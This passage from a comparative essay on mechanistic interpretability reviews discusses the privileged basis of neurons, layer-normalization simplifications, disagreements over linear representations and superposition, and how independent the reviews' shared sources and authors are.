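Ferrando and colleagues partly answer the criticism that the research relies on narrow tasks. They cite Jack Merullo and co-authors, who found that results about particular heads can carry over from one task to another, so a model may reuse a modest set of general parts. That finding, however, does little to show that results from small models hold in large ones. The criticism that the research focuses on small models is also weaker than it was in 2024, because the single-neuron studies of 2026 include models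 with tens of billions of parameters.

#### A shared proof and a shared simplification

Three of the reviews also explain why single neurons are a sensible thing to study in feedforward blocks but single entries of the residual stream are not. Ferrando and colleagues give the argument in a line of algebra. If a network only multiplies by two matrices, an engineer can insert any rotation O between them and undo it straight away:

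xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂)

The output is the same, so nothing distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones. A nonlinear function applied to each entry changes this. If the middle vector is (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore matter, and Bereska and Gavves, like Barez and colleagues, call them a "privileged basis". This gives some reason to expect features to line up with the neurons, but doesn't show that they do.

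The reviews also mostly simplify layer normalization, either leaving it out of their equations or treating its scaling factor as a constant. Rai and colleagues report evidence for and against this simplification. Stefan Heimersheim removed the normalization from GPT-2 small and repaired the model by fine-tuning it on a small fraction of the training data, which suggests that the core computation does not need normalization. But Alessandro Stolfo and co-authors proposed that normalization is important for regulating a model's confidence. Leaving it out is probably safer for studying which answer a model ranks highest than for studying its confidence in that answer.

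### Where they part

The reviews differ most clearly on how far to trust the linear representation hypothesis. Bereska and Gavves accept the circular representation of weekdays as an exception but conclude that the evidence "largely supports" the hypothesis in many contexts. Rai and colleagues call the findings contradictory and want research to "either validate or refute" it. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

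Part of this difference comes from the wording of the hypothesis. Bereska and Gavves say that features are directions, so a circle that needs two dimensions is a counterexample. Ferrando and colleagues say that features are linear subspaces, which can have several dimensions, so the same circle fits. The recurrent networks that distinguish items by a vector's length are a problem for both versions.

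The disagreement affects how a researcher interprets a failed linear probe. Bereska and Gavves would take the failure as a sign that the model does not represent the feature explicitly, while someone who regards linearity as an approximation should consider that the model may represent it in another form.

Two reviews from 2026 disagree about superposition. Zhang and colleagues present it as the reason neurons respond to unrelated things, and describe SAEs as a principled way to undo it. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, and point out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The success of SAEs is therefore weak evidence for superposition, though researchers often cite it as support.

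The reviews also disagree, less obviously, about what follows from finding a mechanism. The guide by Zhang and colleagues goes from locating a part of a model to altering it, but Ferrando and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both cite Peter Hase and co-authors' finding that the part a researcher locates is not always the best one to edit. Barez and colleagues add that other parts may compensate for a change and that an intervention may not transfer to another model. A developer can still follow the "locate, steer, improve" sequence, but should test separately whether the model improved, since a correct diagnosis does not guarantee an improvement.

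### How independent the agreement is

Agreement among the seven reviews is better evidence than a single review only if their authors reached their conclusions separately. Many of them appear to have done so, since the reviews by Bereska and Gavves, Ferrando and colleagues, Rai and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues have no authors in common.

The 2026 survey is less independent because some of its contributors also worked on earlier papers. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, two of its senior advisors, co-wrote the paper by Sharkey and colleagues, which has 29 authors. Ziyu Yao worked on both the survey and the review by Rai and colleagues, and Naomi Saphra co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, the paper on the field's name. Hassan Sajjad, another senior advisor, led a 2022 survey of research on single neurons. The 2026 survey has 27 authors and does more than repeat these contributors' earlier views, but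 it should not be counted as an independent opinion on every point.

Reviews by different authors can also draw on each other. The review by Bereska and Gavves and the primer by Ferrando and colleagues cite each other as concurrent work, and they make the same three criticisms of patching in the same order: prompts take effort to design, people must pick out the important subgraphs, and patching has side effects in later components. Both then suggest automated circuit discovery, gradient approximations and a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita as remedies, again in that order. The inclusion of Ferrando's own method suggests that the list began in the primer, although a common source is possible. Either way, the two assessments of patching are not independent.

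The phrase "streetlight interpretability" has a similar history. Rai and colleagues use it for studies of simple behaviours with no practical application, and credit it to Bereska and Gavves and to earlier posts, including one by Stephen Casper. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Sharkey and colleagues, and the revised version of that paper uses the phrase. Three reviews therefore make the criticism, but at least part of it goes back to Casper.

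Most of the reviews also draw on the same small set of studies. All six in the table cite the 2023 work on SAEs by Trenton Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic. At least five cite the Mary and John circuit, and at least five cite Yonatan Belinkov's review of probing.

Four reviews describe feedforward blocks as storing or retrieving knowledge, but all four draw on the same 2021 paper, so their agreement does not amount to four separate findings. In that paper, Mor Geva and co-authors proposed that the blocks work like a memory, in which the first matrix recognises a pattern and the second supplies the stored information. Ferrando and colleagues, Rai and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this description. Barez and colleagues, with Geva as an advisor, cite the paper when they say that the blocks often retrieve factual knowledge. Later experiments by other groups support part of the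 account, but Rai and colleagues also report studies in which attention heads store knowledge.

Overlap in the reviews' sources matters more for some claims than for others. The warning about probes would be right even if every review had copied it from Belinkov, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. They can also count how many circuits come from small models. Overlap weakens claims about the internal workings of networks more, such as superposition or the memory account, because these depend on whether a few experiments on a few models are typical. Shared sources could also make the field look narrower than it is. If the reviews all chose the Mary and John circuit because it is famous, their examples would overstate how much of the field's work is on GPT-2 small.

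### What later authors took from the reviews

The reviews' influence on one another is clearest in specific borrowings. Zhang et al. based their diagram of a transformer block on one by Ferrando et al. Barez et al. cite Sharkey et al. for the weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, and say they build on surveys including those by Bereska and Gavves, Ferrando et al., Rai et al., and Zhang. The review by Rai et al. also reached a conference audience through the ICML tutorial of July 2025.

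Later authors are sometimes less cautious than earlier ones. The practical guide by Zhang and colleagues has a narrower purpose than its predecessors, so its background chapter is short. In it, they repeat the earlier accounts of the residual stream and of the split between where a head attends and what it copies, and they give superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. Ferrando and colleagues had offered superposition as only one of two possible explanations. A newcomer who starts with the practical guide would learn the superposition hypothesis as fact, and then SAEs as the solution to superposition.
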